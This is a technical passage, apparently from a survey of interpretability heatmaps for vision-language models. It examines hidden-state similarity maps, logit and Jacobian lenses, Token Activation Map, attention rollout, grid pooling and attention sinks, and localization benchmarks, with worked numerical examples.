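At layer 0, before the first transformer layer, the hidden state of "bus" is the model's fixed vector for that word, so the map is the same for "What colour is the bus?" and "Is the bus moving?". In later layers, its hidden state also includes information from the image and the words before it, but not from the words after it. In "the bus on the left", for example, the hidden state of "bus" contains nothing about "left".

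The answer position can attend to the whole question, but at layer 0 its hidden state is only the embedding of a punctuation mark or turn marker. Through the layers, that state comes to represent the next word. A late-layer map from this position may therefore highlight anything in the image that resembles the answer "Red", including a red coat on the pavement.

Context-Aware Attention Intervention, a technique meant to stop models from describing objects that aren't in the image, computes its similarity map at layer 0. In *See Only When Needed*, Lei, Lyu and colleagues (2026) take the cosine similarity $s_i$ between the last text token and each image token $i$ at that layer and pass it through a sigmoid, $w_i = 1/(1 + e^{-s_i})$. When the model's next-word prediction is uncertain, they raise its attention scores on the image tokens in deeper layers, in proportion to $w_i$. They support the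 choice of layer 0 with maps for the question "Is there a black dog in the image?", where the layer-0 map highlighted the dog and maps from deeper layers were less focused on it.

The sigmoid removes much of the map's contrast. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the weights lie between 0.27 and 0.73, so even irrelevant patches get a boost, and a patch with zero similarity to the word still gets 0.5. As Lei and colleagues write the algorithm, the text vector comes from the last token already in the sequence, so when the model is choosing the noun after "a", the patches are compared with "a".

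The attention change alone still reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that mentioned an absent object from 56.6% to 43.6%. But this result depends on the whole intervention, including the rule for when to apply it, so it is only indirect evidence that the map highlighted the right patches.

Maps from different layers can differ mainly because the text token has changed. Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) tracked hidden states through the 18 layers of PaliGemma-3B in *Process then Retrieve*. At layer 7, the text tokens changed sharply while the image tokens hardly changed. Even late in the network, the cosine similarity between an image token's hidden states in consecutive layers averaged about 0.91.

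Hidden states could still drift at that figure, since four changes of this size in the same direction would turn a vector by about 90 degrees. However, when Shanbhag and colleagues copied image hidden states from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, the model's output barely changed, so any drift seems to have mattered little to the answer.

Some layers can produce an inverted map, in which the patches of the object named in the text score lower than the background. *Blind to Position, Biased in Language* (An, Kang and colleagues, 2025) found this at several middle layers of CLIP-type encoders, which process images and text in separate networks and compare the resulting vectors by cosine similarity. An and colleagues corrected the inversion by reversing the sign of the patch vectors.

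Middle layers were still useful because they kept more information about position than the last layer. When the researchers shuffled an image's tiles, patch features in the middle layers changed more than the final embedding did.

These results come from CLIP-type encoders, so they don't show that the decoder of a vision-language model also has inverted layers. They are still a reason not to choose a layer by eye. Someone who tries several layers and both signs until the map covers the bus has used their own knowledge of where the bus is, so the map isn't evidence that the model located it.

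### Why image and text vectors are hard to compare

A projector gives image tokens the same number of coordinates as word vectors, but the two groups can still occupy different regions of the space. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, trained a projector to connect a vision encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters, without changing the language model. They measured the cosine between the average hidden state of the image tokens and that of the text tokens. Over 18 photographs, the cosine was 0.02 at the input, 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 at the last layer.

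Such a gap doesn't necessarily change the ranking of patches. In the example with P1, P2 and P3, suppose T had a third coordinate of 10 and the patches had zero there. The cosines would shrink from 0, 0.8 and 0.8 to 0, 0.08 and 0.08, but their order would stay the same. The gap causes trouble if little else connects the patches to the right words.

Lee and colleagues found this at the input of their model. They subtracted the vocabulary's average vector from both the image tokens and the word vectors, then found the word vector most similar to each image token. These best matches had an average cosine similarity of 0.059, compared with 0.057 for random vectors. A layer-0 map in this model would be close to noise, although Lei and colleagues got a usable one from layer 0 of LLaVA-1.5. Training may explain the difference, because LLaVA-1.5's language model was also trained on images, while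 Lee and colleagues left theirs frozen.

High similarity in the late layers causes the opposite problem by shrinking the differences between patches. If T and all the patches share a third coordinate of 10, the cosine with T becomes 0.990 for P1 and 0.998 for P2. The difference between background and object falls from 0.8 to 0.008, so small amounts of noise would look like structure after rescaling.

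If the third coordinate also varies between patches, it can reverse the order. With values of 30 for P1 and 5 for P2, the cosines are 0.994 and 0.991, so the background scores higher because of a coordinate unrelated to the object. A few large dimensions can dominate a cosine in this way, and how often they do depends on the model. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) links the reliability of cosine similarity to an encoder's anisotropy, the tendency of its vectors to cluster in a few directions, and offers a check for it. The paper covers text embeddings, not image tokens.

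Mean-centring is the usual remedy. It subtracts the average image vector from each image token and the average text vector from the text token before taking the cosine:

$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i - \mu_{\text{image}}, \qquad \tilde{h}_t = h_t - \mu_{\text{text}}.$$

This removes a coordinate that all tokens share equally and would restore the original cosines of 0 and 0.8. It doesn't fix a large coordinate that varies from patch to patch. The averages also need to come from many images and prompts. In a close-up of a bus with a strip of sky, most patches show the bus, so subtracting that image's own average would remove much of the bus and make the sky stand out.

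### What a cosine measures

Even with well-behaved vectors, cosine may not measure similarity of meaning. In *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed that it can give arbitrary results for learned vectors. They studied models that learn two sets of vectors, such as one for users and one for films, and make predictions from dot products between the sets. Multiplying a coordinate by ten in one set and dividing it by ten in the other leaves every prediction unchanged but can change the cosines within each set.

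The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 1) have a dot product of 4 and a cosine of 0.8. Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 in one vector and dividing it by 10 in the other gives (10, 2) and (0.2, 1). The dot product is still 4, but the cosine is now 0.38. If training rewards only the dot product, it doesn't favor either cosine.

Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training without normalization. If training keeps all vectors at length 1, this freedom to rescale disappears and the cosine is well defined. CLIP meets that condition because its training compares normalized image and caption vectors by their cosine.

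Neither argument applies directly to the hidden states of a language model. A decoder rescales its hidden states at every layer, which rules out most changes of the kind Steck and colleagues describe. But standard training rewards correct next-word predictions, which the decoder can make by comparing tokens through its query and key matrices. It doesn't reward a high cosine similarity between the word "bus" and a patch that shows one, so any agreement between the raw hidden states is a by-product.

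Cosine similarity also has limits when a model is trained to optimize it. In *Is CLIP ideal?*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) proved, under simplifying assumptions, that no CLIP-type embedding space can both identify the objects in an image and correctly represent which attribute belongs to which object. The same holds for spatial relations and negation. For example, a CLIP-based search for "not a yellow coat" can return yellow coats. Their proof applies to a single vector for the whole image. To avoid this limit, they keep the full table of cosines between patches and words and train a small network to interpret it. Such a table retains the image's layout, but they needed the trained network to turn that layout into a better score.

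Another source of error is that the vision encoder mixes information between patches. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for not relying on cosine similarity in *Reading Images Like Texts*. They stopped LLaVA-1.5-7B's vision encoder after each layer in turn, passed the output through the rest of the model and decoded every image token into a word. Over 50 images, words for local attributes such as "fur" became common from about layer 5 and peaked near layer 15, after which object names such as "bear" replaced them.

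A patch of fur enters the language model with a vector that means something like "bear", information that could only have come from the surrounding patches. This helps a similarity map cover the whole animal. But a patch of rock next to the bear may also carry some of this information, and the map doesn't distinguish patches that show the object from patches that have only absorbed information about it.

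### Reading image tokens through the output layer

The logit lens replaces the hidden state of the text token with a vector from the model's output layer. That layer holds one vector $u_w$ for each word $w$ in the vocabulary, and the model normally uses these vectors to score possible next words. The logit lens applies them to the hidden state of an image token instead, usually after the model's final rescaling step:

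$$z_i(w) = u_w \cdot h_i^{(\ell)}.$$

Researchers then turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax, or record a word's rank, which is 1 plus the number of words with a higher score. The values for "bus" at every image token form a map. This is like a similarity map that uses the output vector for "bus" as its text vector, except that the values also depend on the lengths of the vectors and the scores of other words.

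Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied the technique to LLaVA and found that many image tokens in the late layers decoded to words for what their patches showed. This surprised them, because training pushes the hidden state of a text token towards the next word but doesn't train image tokens to predict one. They also found global features, such as the number of objects, in background tokens, so the location of a decoded word can be misleading.

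The output layer connects the map to the model's vocabulary, but not to its answer. A patch that decodes to "bus" shows that the model has encoded a bus there. But when the image comes before the question, the patch would decode to "bus" whatever the user asked.

The readings can also be wrong about what a hidden state encodes. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found the logit lens unreliable on some text models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and noted that a model may represent the same feature differently from one layer to the next. The output vectors fit the last layer, so they may miss information that an earlier layer holds in another form. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) describes image tokens in layers 26 to 28 that decoded to commas, "a" and "in". After a direction common to text was removed, the same kind of tokens decoded to words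 such as "bench" and "refrigerator".

Lee and colleagues compared the logit lens with an alternative that accounts for the remaining layers. Their Jacobian lens measures how much a small change in a hidden state at layer $\ell$ would change a word's score at the end of the model:

$$v_{w,\ell} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial (u_w \cdot h^{\text{final}})}{\partial h^{(\ell)}}\right],$$

averaged over 23 images. The vector $v_{w,\ell}$ then takes the place of $u_w$. On photographs of a dog on grass, the logit lens favoured "grass" over "dog" on the dog's own patches in the early layers, and "dog" began to win only in the middle layers. With the Jacobian lens, "dog" was already ahead on the dog's patches at layer 12, and "grass" stayed ahead on the lawn. In a check with cat photographs, the logit lens ranked "dog" above "cat" on the cat until about layer 45 of 78. An early-layer logit-lens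 map of this model would therefore partly reflect which words the language model favours in general.

In a test of whether the Jacobian vectors influence the answer, adding the vector for "cat" to the image tokens that showed a dog raised the score of "cat" above that of "dog" in at least 22 of 24 trials. Random vectors and the logit lens's output vectors changed the result in at most one trial. The same procedure changed almost no answers in three smaller models from the Qwen3 family, although these models also recognized the animals correctly. A direction that helps interpret one model's image tokens may therefore have no influence on another model's answers.

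Another option is to compare image tokens with words in context. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) searches for the phrase in which a word's hidden state is closest to an image token. Its matches include "five stars on the side of the bus", which describes a patch more precisely than "bus" would. According to Shanbhag and colleagues, *LatentLens* also found that image tokens at layer 0 resemble text hidden states from later layers more than those from early ones. If so, the standard similarity map, which compares a word and a patch at the same layer, may not give the best match.

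Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, report that logit-lens maps often work poorly on Qwen2.5-VL, a newer model than LLaVA. They retrain the model so that patches inside an object's labelled box score high for the object's name and patches outside score low. Retraining sharpens the maps, but they no longer describe the original model, as with the input vectors that Cheraghian and colleagues trained.

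### Token Activation Map

A logit-lens map for one word often contains traces of other words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, noticed this in captions. For example, after the model had written "plate", the map for the later word "fork" was also bright on the plate. Their method, Token Activation Map (TAM), subtracts these traces.

It begins with a simple output-layer map for each word in the prompt and the answer. For word $w$, the map is the dot product of $u_w$ with each image token's final features, with negative values set to zero. To correct the map $A$ for "fork", TAM then takes these steps:

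1. Score every earlier text token by how strongly its own features point towards "fork". Any earlier "fork" gets a score of zero, so that the word doesn't cancel itself.
2. Average the maps of the earlier tokens, weighted by these scores, to get an interference map $E$.
3. Find the number $s$ that makes $sE$ as close as possible to $A$ by least squares, subtract $sE$ from $A$ and filter the result.
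4. Set negative values to zero.

The filter sorts the values in each 3 by 3 window and averages them, with the largest weight on the median. This removes isolated bright patches.

In an invented example, three patches show a plate, a fork and a tablecloth. The map for "fork" is (4, 5, 0), almost as bright on the plate as on the fork, and the interference map from "plate" is (5, 1, 0). The best scale is $s = 25/26$, or about 0.96. Subtracting the scaled interference map gives roughly (−0.8, 4.0, 0), and setting the negative value to zero leaves only the fork.

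Li, Wang and colleagues compared TAM with other methods on captions for 5,000 photographs from the COCO dataset, using Qwen2-VL-2B. For words that name objects, they measured the overlap between the bright part of the map and the labelled object (the shared area divided by the combined area). For function words such as "the", which should not highlight anything, they measured how much of the map stayed dark. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a blank map can't score well.

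| Method | Object words (%) | Function words (%) | Combined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 8.2 | 92.9 | 15.1 |
| Attention rollout | 5.7 | 96.5 | 10.8 |
| Output-layer map without TAM's corrections | 21.2 | 51.9 | 30.1 |
| TAM | 27.4 | 68.4 | 39.1 |

Rollout did worst on objects because its maps were almost empty. Such maps score low even when their bright patches are in the right place, since three patches on a bus cover very little of it. TAM's corrections also improved the combined score by 5 to 11 points on each of seven models from three families.

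Part of the gain came from the filter, which uses no information from the model beyond the map itself. The subtraction alone raised the combined score from 30.1 to 33.8, and the filter alone raised it to 31.6. For object words, the filter helped more than the subtraction.

Li, Wang and colleagues call the subtraction "estimated causal inference", but it involves no intervention. It removes whatever the map for "fork" shares with the maps for related words, and sometimes the shared part is the real cause. Suppose the model generated "fork" only because the image contained a plate and forks usually lie next to plates. The plate patches would then be the correct explanation, but TAM would tend to erase them. The evaluation wouldn't count this as an error, because it scores maps on how well they match labelled objects. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested plausibility and not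 faithfulness. They argue that deletion tests are hard to interpret for long answers because altering the image changes the text the model generates.

### Rollout and similarity side by side

The table compares the two basic maps for a decoder with a causal mask and the image before the question.

| | Attention rollout | Hidden-state similarity map |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Attention weights | Hidden states of one text token and all image tokens |
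| Direction | Runs from a token back to the tokens it attended to; never negative | None, since swapping the two tokens gives the same value; can be negative |
| Layers used | All layers, or a chosen range, multiplied together | One chosen layer |
| Dependence on the question | Through the attention weights of tokens after the image | Only through the chosen text token; for a question word at layer 0, no effect from the rest of the question |
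| Cost | One run that returns every layer's attention weights, which fast attention software doesn't provide, plus the matrix products | One run plus one cosine per image token |
| Typical error | Highlights a patch that drew attention but contributed little, like P1 | Highlights a patch that resembles the word but had no route to the answer, like P3 |

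## Pooling image patches into a coarse grid

Attention rollout and hidden-state similarity maps both give every image token a value, which makes 576 values for LLaVA-1.5. Before comparing or testing maps, researchers often pool these values by dividing the image into a coarse grid, such as 8 by 8 cells, and combining the values of all tokens in each cell into one. Pooling can change which part of the image ranks first.

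One reason to pool is to reduce noise. If the errors in nine neighbouring values are independent, averaging the values cuts the typical error to a third. But the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches, so neighbouring tokens may share some of their error, and the real gain is probably smaller.

Pooling also makes it possible to compare models that have different numbers of image tokens. Each cell of an 8 by 8 grid covers 1/64 of the image in any model, and contains nine tokens in LLaVA-1.5 and four in Gemma 3.

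Equal areas matter most in deletion tests, because deleting a larger area is more likely to change the answer. The nine highest-ranked tokens cover 1.6% of the image in LLaVA-1.5 but 3.5% in Gemma 3. *AnswerMap* (2026), which compares several kinds of map, therefore deletes cells of a shared 8 by 8 grid.

### Four pooling rules and one attention sink

Pooling a grid of 24 by 24 tokens into 8 by 8 cells puts a 3 by 3 block of tokens in each cell. The cell's value can be the sum, mean, maximum or median of the nine token values. As long as every cell has nine tokens, the sum and the mean differ only in scale. The maximum keeps only the highest value. The median is the fifth of the nine values in order, so up to four extreme values can't move it far.

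The choice matters when the image contains an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of the question. Suppose one sink receives 0.30 of the attention to an image, and an object exactly fills one cell, whose nine tokens receive 0.01 each. The other 566 tokens receive the remaining 0.61, or about 0.0011 each. Before pooling, the sink has 30 times as much attention as any object token.

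| Rule | Sink's cell | Object's cell | Any other cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.309 | 0.090 | 0.0097 | Sink leads 3.4 to 1 |
| Mean | 0.034 | 0.010 | 0.0011 | Sink leads 3.4 to 1 |
| Maximum | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.0011 | Sink leads 30 to 1 |
| Median | 0.0011 | 0.010 | 0.0011 | Object leads 9.3 to 1 |

The sum and the mean dilute the sink without removing it, so the brightest cell is still the wrong one. With the median, the brightest cell is the object's, but only because the object fills that cell. If the object were one token further right and one further down, its nine tokens would be split four, two, two and one across four cells. No cell would then have the five object tokens needed to raise its median, and the map would be flat. The median suppresses a small object just as it suppresses a sink, because both are a few high values among low ones.

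Attention can be very uneven in practice too. In *VisionQ* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge the output of computer-vision methods, 10 to 13% of each image's 280 tokens received 86 to 91% of the attention from the answer position. On average, they received at least 40 times as much attention per token as the rest. The concentration alone doesn't show whether these tokens were sinks or the evidence the model needed.

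### Tokens that don't fit the grid

A 20 by 20 grid of tokens doesn't divide evenly into 8 by 8 cells. If each token goes to the cell that contains its top-left corner, cells hold four, six or nine tokens. Summing the tokens in each cell would then make some cells of a uniform map 2.25 times as bright as others. Taking the mean removes this pattern. Taking the maximum may keep part of it, because the highest of nine noisy values tends to exceed the highest of four. Splitting each token that crosses a boundary according to how much of its area lies in each cell is cleaner, and gives every cell the equivalent of 6.25 tokens.

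Some researchers interpolate instead. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, interpolated attention rollout and several other maps to get patch scores before its deletion tests. Interpolation can be risky when the new grid is much coarser. With the usual alignment and no smoothing, bilinear interpolation from 24 by 24 to 8 by 8 uses only the middle token of each 3 by 3 block, so a sink would keep its full value there and vanish anywhere else in the block.

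There is also some indirect evidence for lining up cells with patches. In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the vision encoders of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B images made of coloured squares, then trained a small network to recover the colours from each encoder's output. The network recovered squares that lay inside a single patch more accurately than squares split between patches. Accuracy was higher for a 48 by 48 grid of squares, in which each block of 3 by 3 squares exactly covers 2 by 2 patches, than for neighbouring grid sizes. The experiment measured what the encoder retains and involved no heatmaps, but it is a reason to prefer cells that contain a whole number of tokens.

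When a model merges patches into image tokens, its map is already coarse before pooling. For the 512-pixel images in that experiment, one cell of an 8 by 8 grid holds four of Qwen3-VL's image tokens, which represent 16 patches. In Gemma 3, a cell also holds four image tokens, but they represent 64 patches.

Image tiling needs more bookkeeping, because a token's position in the sequence no longer gives its place in the photograph. Suppose a model receives four tiles, arranged 2 by 2, and a smaller copy of the whole image, each as 576 tokens. Each cell of an 8 by 8 grid then contains 36 tile tokens and nine tokens from the copy. Attention weights from both sets can be added, since they are shares of the same total. Averaging cosines over all 45 tokens would give the tiles four fifths of the influence, so it is safer to pool the two sets separately and show two maps.

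Some tokens don't correspond to any image patch. These include line-break markers between rows of patches and register tokens, which are extra learned vectors that some vision encoders use to store global information. Their values should stay out of the grid, but the share of attention they received should appear next to the map. If they received 60%, the map accounts for only the other 40%, however bright it looks after rescaling.

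### The order of operations

Pooling each layer's attention matrix before multiplying the matrices together would reduce the computation in attention rollout. The part covering attention between image tokens would shrink from 576 by 576 entries to 64 by 64, 81 times fewer. But the result generally differs from pooling the finished map.

Let $S$ be a matrix with one row per token and one column per cell, with a 1 where the token belongs to the cell and zeros elsewhere. Let $M$ be the matrix that averages the rows of all tokens in each cell. Every text token counts as a cell of its own. Pooling the finished rollout by sum gives

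$$M\hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)}S,$$

while rolling out the pooled matrices gives

$$(M\hat{A}^{(L)}S) \cdots (M\hat{A}^{(2)}S)(M\hat{A}^{(1)}S).$$

The second product has an extra $SM$ between adjacent layers, which replaces each token's row with the average of the rows in its cell. The two products are still equal if, in every layer but the last, all tokens in a cell give the same total attention to each cell. Otherwise, they are equal only in special cases.

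A small example shows how much they can differ. Cell X contains the tokens x1 and x2, and cell Y contains two other tokens. In layer 1, after mixing with the identity matrix, x1 keeps half its weight in X and puts half on Y, while x2 keeps all its weight in X. The answer position T puts all its weight on itself in layer 1. In layer 2, it puts 0.4 on x1, 0 on x2 and 0.6 on itself.

The finished rollout splits the 0.4 evenly, so X and Y get 0.2 each. Pooling first replaces x1 and x2 with their average, which has three quarters of its weight in X, so X gets 0.3 and Y gets 0.1. If T had attended to x2 instead of x1, the finished rollout would have given all 0.4 to X. Pooling first would still have given 0.3 to X and 0.1 to Y, because averaging removes the information about which of the two tokens T attended to.

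A causal mask makes the condition almost impossible to meet. In LLaVA-1.5's decoder, the first image token can't attend to any other patch. The last token in the same 3 by 3 cell comes two rows later and can attend to patches in every cell along the top of the image. Pooling should therefore come after the multiplication. This adds little computation when only one answer position matters, since rollout then needs only one row.

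Gradient-weighted relevance and Decomposed Attention Fusion set negative values to zero, and the result also depends on whether this is done before or after pooling. If a cell contains two tokens at 0.02 and two at −0.02, zeroing first gives a mean of 0.01, while pooling first gives 0.

For similarity maps, the question is whether to average the cosines or the hidden states. Suppose a cell contains the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the word's vector is (1, 0). The cosines are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The mean vector is (0.5, 0.5), and its cosine with the word is 0.71. When all $n$ hidden states in a cell have length 1, the two results are related by

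$$\cos(h_t, \bar{h}) = \frac{1}{\lVert \bar{h} \rVert} \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos(h_t, h_i),$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the mean vector. The more the vectors in a cell differ, the shorter their mean and the larger the boost. Averaging hidden states therefore favours mixed cells, such as one that is half bus and half sky, over equally similar cells with uniform content.

Unequal lengths can have the opposite effect. If the second vector is (0, 10), the mean cosine is still 0.5, but the cosine of the mean vector falls to 0.10 because the longer vector dominates the mean. Averaging the cosines avoids both problems. It also limits the effect of outliers, since no cosine can exceed 1, while one attention weight can be hundreds of times as large as its neighbours.

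### Two uses of pooled rollout maps

Yang and colleagues used pooled rollout maps in their circuit-tracing work on Gemma 3. They wanted to know what learned features inside the language model represent. Some of those features are active on image tokens, which are hard to interpret on their own because they can't be read directly like words. So for each image token, they computed a map of where the vision encoder had gathered that token's information.

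In each of the encoder's last few layers, they kept the heads with the lowest entropy, meaning the most concentrated attention, and averaged them before applying rollout. Then they pooled the values in non-overlapping square blocks, enlarged the result to the image's size and normalized it. They did no further cleaning so that human experts would see the raw information.

They found that the maps were sometimes hard to read and failed to pick out the relevant region. The choice of heads may be part of the reason, since a head that always attends to one sink has very low entropy and would pass the filter. As printed, their formula also puts the earliest layer on the left of the product, the reverse of the original algorithm, which generally gives a different matrix. Even a perfect map of this kind would not show how the language model used the image token, because it covers only the encoder.

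In *Look Where It Matters*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2026) used rollout to decide where a robot should look more closely. Their model, AtVLA, takes a camera image and an instruction and produces movements. It samples four movements, and if they differ too much, it computes a 16 by 16 rollout map from the movement tokens to the image tokens, excluding the register tokens. AtVLA enlarges this map to 224 by 224 pixels and searches it for the best square window. It then crops that part of the original camera image and encodes it again at higher resolution.

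The windows are 84, 112 or 140 pixels wide (6, 8 or 10 tokens) and move one token at a time. Each window's score is its mean value minus the mean of a narrow ring around it. This is pooling with a movable cell, which is less likely than a fixed grid to cut an object in two. Cui and colleagues designed the score to discourage small windows around isolated peaks, but it doesn't remove a strong sink. In the invented 576-token case, a 6 by 6 window around the sink would still score about 3.7 times as high as one around the object.

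AtVLA instead deals with sinks during training, by giving the encoder register tokens to absorb global information and rewarding attention that falls inside labelled object regions. Average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, rose from 94.2% to 98.4%. Registers without cropping reached 97.2%, so at most a small part of the gain came from the rollout-guided crops. Because AtVLA trains attention to fall on objects, this result is weak evidence about rollout in an ordinary vision-language model.

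### What a coarse grid loses

Pooling weakens the signal from small objects the most. If an object occupies a single token with a value of 0.01, and the background tokens have 0.0011 each, the object's token is about 9 times as high as the background. After averaging over nine tokens, its cell is only 1.9 times as high.

Pooling also makes object boundaries less accurate. The pooled map can match the label of a 3 by 3 token object perfectly if the object fills exactly one cell, but if the object is shifted by one token in both directions, no choice of cells overlaps it by more than 29% (shared area divided by combined area), even if the original map was perfect. Repeating the pooling with a shifted grid shows whether a result depends on how the object lines up with the cells.

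Enlarging a coarse map doesn't restore detail. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Seeing Before Colliding*, computed attention rollout for a version of CLIP with 32-pixel patches to see which parts of a simulated racetrack it attended to. The enlarged map covers 50,176 pixels but contains only 49 values, and they used it only as a qualitative check. Even a 14 by 14 map was too coarse to separate fingers in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026).

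*VIEScore2* (2026) measures this loss directly. It describes a model that marks defects in images by listing grid cells. Converting the labelled areas to cells, without a model, gave an overlap with the original pixels of 0.535 on a 12 by 12 grid and 0.615 on a 16 by 16 grid. A map on either grid probably couldn't do much better on that data. The trained model scored 0.235 and 0.231 on those grids, and 0.192 on a 32 by 32 grid. The finest grid required much longer answers, which may explain its lower score. Answer length wouldn't affect a heatmap.

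Coarse cells seem to do less harm in deletion tests. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) compared 4 by 4, 7 by 7 and 14 by 14 grids on a small subset of the images, using a method that scores combinations of image cells, and concluded that coarse cells were better suited to deletion than to pixel-level localization. In *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026), the proposed method kept its lead in deletion and insertion tests on grids from 4 by 4 to 8 by 8, so cell size within that range did not change which method scored best.

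Cheraghian and colleagues use rollout maps at two resolutions, which are closer to the maps discussed here. The full-resolution map of single frames worked better for queries that describe an object directly, while a map with half as many tokens per side worked better for queries that require reasoning. But the coarser map also combined eight frames of video, so its advantage may come from the added context.

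None of these experiments pools the same rollout or similarity map from a vision-language model at several cell sizes and compares the scores. *AnswerMap* varied its grid size and found the best agreement at 6 by 6, but it fills its cells by asking the model about separate strips of the image. A study that relies on pooled maps should therefore test more than one grid size.

### What to report with a pooled map

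- The size of the original token grid and of the pooled grid, including any merging of patches inside the model.
- The pooling rule, and how it treats tokens that lie across cell boundaries.
- How tiles and smaller copies of the image were combined.
- Which tokens were left out, and what share of the attention they held.
- Whether pooling came before or after multiplying layers, taking cosines, zeroing negative values and rescaling.
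- The map before pooling, so that a single dominant token is visible.
- Whether the top-ranked region changes with another pooling rule, another cell size or a shifted grid.

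## Comparing maps with labelled regions and correct answers

The most common check on a heatmap is a localization test, which compares the map with a region that a person has labelled. A researcher draws a box around the bus in the street photograph, asks the model about the bus and measures how well the map's high values fall inside the box.

Researchers score localization in several ways. A hit rate records how often the brightest token lies inside the label. Overlap compares the whole bright part of the map with the label. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen token inside the label has a higher value than a randomly chosen one outside it, and chance is 0.5. These scores can differ widely for the same map. If a bus covers 100 tokens and the map has one bright token on the bus and equal values everywhere else, the map scores a hit, but its overlap is 1% and its AUROC is 0.505.

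A high score shows that the map marks the object in question, but not that the answer depended on that object. An object detector with no connection to the model would get an excellent score for "bus". A model that answers "Red" because most buses in its training data were red could also have a map that is bright on the bus. A low score can mean that the map is wrong, or that it correctly marks something the model used outside the box, such as the bus's reflection in a shop window. *AnswerMap* also measures agreement with the region the model points to, but a model can point to the bus without having used it to answer.

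Labels are most informative when the information needed to answer is in only one place, such as a code printed in one corner of a page. If the model reads the code correctly, it must have used that corner, so a map that is dark there is incomplete.

### A planted patch at every position

Zimmermann and Boussard built a benchmark on this idea, Needle-in-a-Patched-Haystack. They sized each image so that its grid matched the model's own patch grid, then placed one special patch at every position in turn. The four datasets become gradually more like real documents:

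- **Patch:** one black patch on a white page.
- **Single-word:** one patch with a word in it, on an otherwise blank page.
- **Multi-words:** one patch with the target word, while all the others contain a different word.
- **Text:** one patch with the target word, surrounded by unrelated filler text.

Some words would have been illegibly small inside one patch, so they span several, and any of those patches counts as correct.

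The researchers tested cosine similarity maps from three models. ColPali and ColQwen are retrieval models, which search scanned pages for matches to a query. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had no retrieval training. For each map, they recorded whether the brightest patch was correct, the average similarity of the correct patches, the share of patches that scored higher than the best correct one, and the distance from the brightest patch to the nearest correct one.

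Accuracy generally improved as the pages looked more like real documents, and wrong guesses were closer to the target. Gemma 3 did best on single words, while the retrieval models did better on pages full of text. This suggests that a similarity map works best on images like those the model was trained on.

ColPali's accuracy on the plain black patch was zero at every position because the patch never ranked first, though it usually ranked high. Its rank varied widely with position. About 1% of patches scored higher at the best position, and about 98% did at the worst. A ring of patches near the bottom-left corner behaved differently from the rest, which Zimmermann and Boussard traced to faulty output from ColPali's vision encoder in that area. ColQwen was biased towards the bottom left. Depending on position, its accuracy ranged from 0 to 100% on the black patch and from 0 to 50% on single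 words.

A test on a few photographs could easily miss such biases, because objects in photographs tend to be near the middle. Moving the same patch across the whole grid separates the effect of position from that of content.

Zimmermann and Boussard also used the Multi-words dataset to compare distractors related in meaning to the target with unrelated ones. Related distractors made localization slightly worse for both retrieval models. The share of patches ranked above the target rose by about 9 percentage points for ColQwen but fell by 14 for Gemma 3. They suggest that retrieval training makes related words more confusing by encouraging matching between individual tokens, but they don't test this explanation.

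### When similarity is the model's decision

Zimmermann and Boussard's objection that cosine similarity takes no account of a model's output fits Gemma 3 better than ColPali. ColPali scores a page $d$ for a query $q$ by

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \sum_i \max_j \,(q_i \cdot d_j),$$

where $q_i$ is the vector for the $i$-th query token and $d_j$ the vector for the $j$-th patch. With vectors of length 1, the dot product is the cosine. Each query token contributes its highest similarity to any patch, so the brightest patch on a token's map is exactly the one that set that token's contribution to the score.

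Even then, the brightest patch may have little effect on the score. If the two best patches have similarities of 0.60 and 0.58, dropping the first lowers the score by only 0.02. Each patch vector also contains information from other parts of the page, so knowing exactly how a vector affects the score doesn't tell us exactly how the pixels in that patch affect it.

Gemma 3 never computes the cosine similarity between a word and an image patch when it generates an answer, so the objection fully applies to models like it.

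The benchmark doesn't separate errors in the map from errors in the model. When the brightest patch is wrong in ColPali, the map accurately shows a poor match, but Gemma 3 might still have been able to read the word if asked, even when its brightest patch is wrong.

### Similarity maps on photographs

Results on photographs depend heavily on the layer. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Fine-Grained Alignment and Enhancing Vision Understanding in Multimodal Language Models*, measured similarity at layer 0. For each labelled object, they averaged the word vectors of its name and computed the cosine similarity between that average and each image token from the projector. Tokens whose similarity exceeded an adaptive threshold formed the predicted region.

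With LLaVA-1.5's architecture, the average overlap with the labelled object was 0.065 when the projector had random weights, 0.142 after its initial training and 0.152 after the full training. Training therefore more than doubled the overlap but left it low. A map that marked the whole photograph would score 0.152 on any object that covers 15.2% of it. The cosines hardly rose, averaging 0.06 with the random projector and 0.07 with the trained one.

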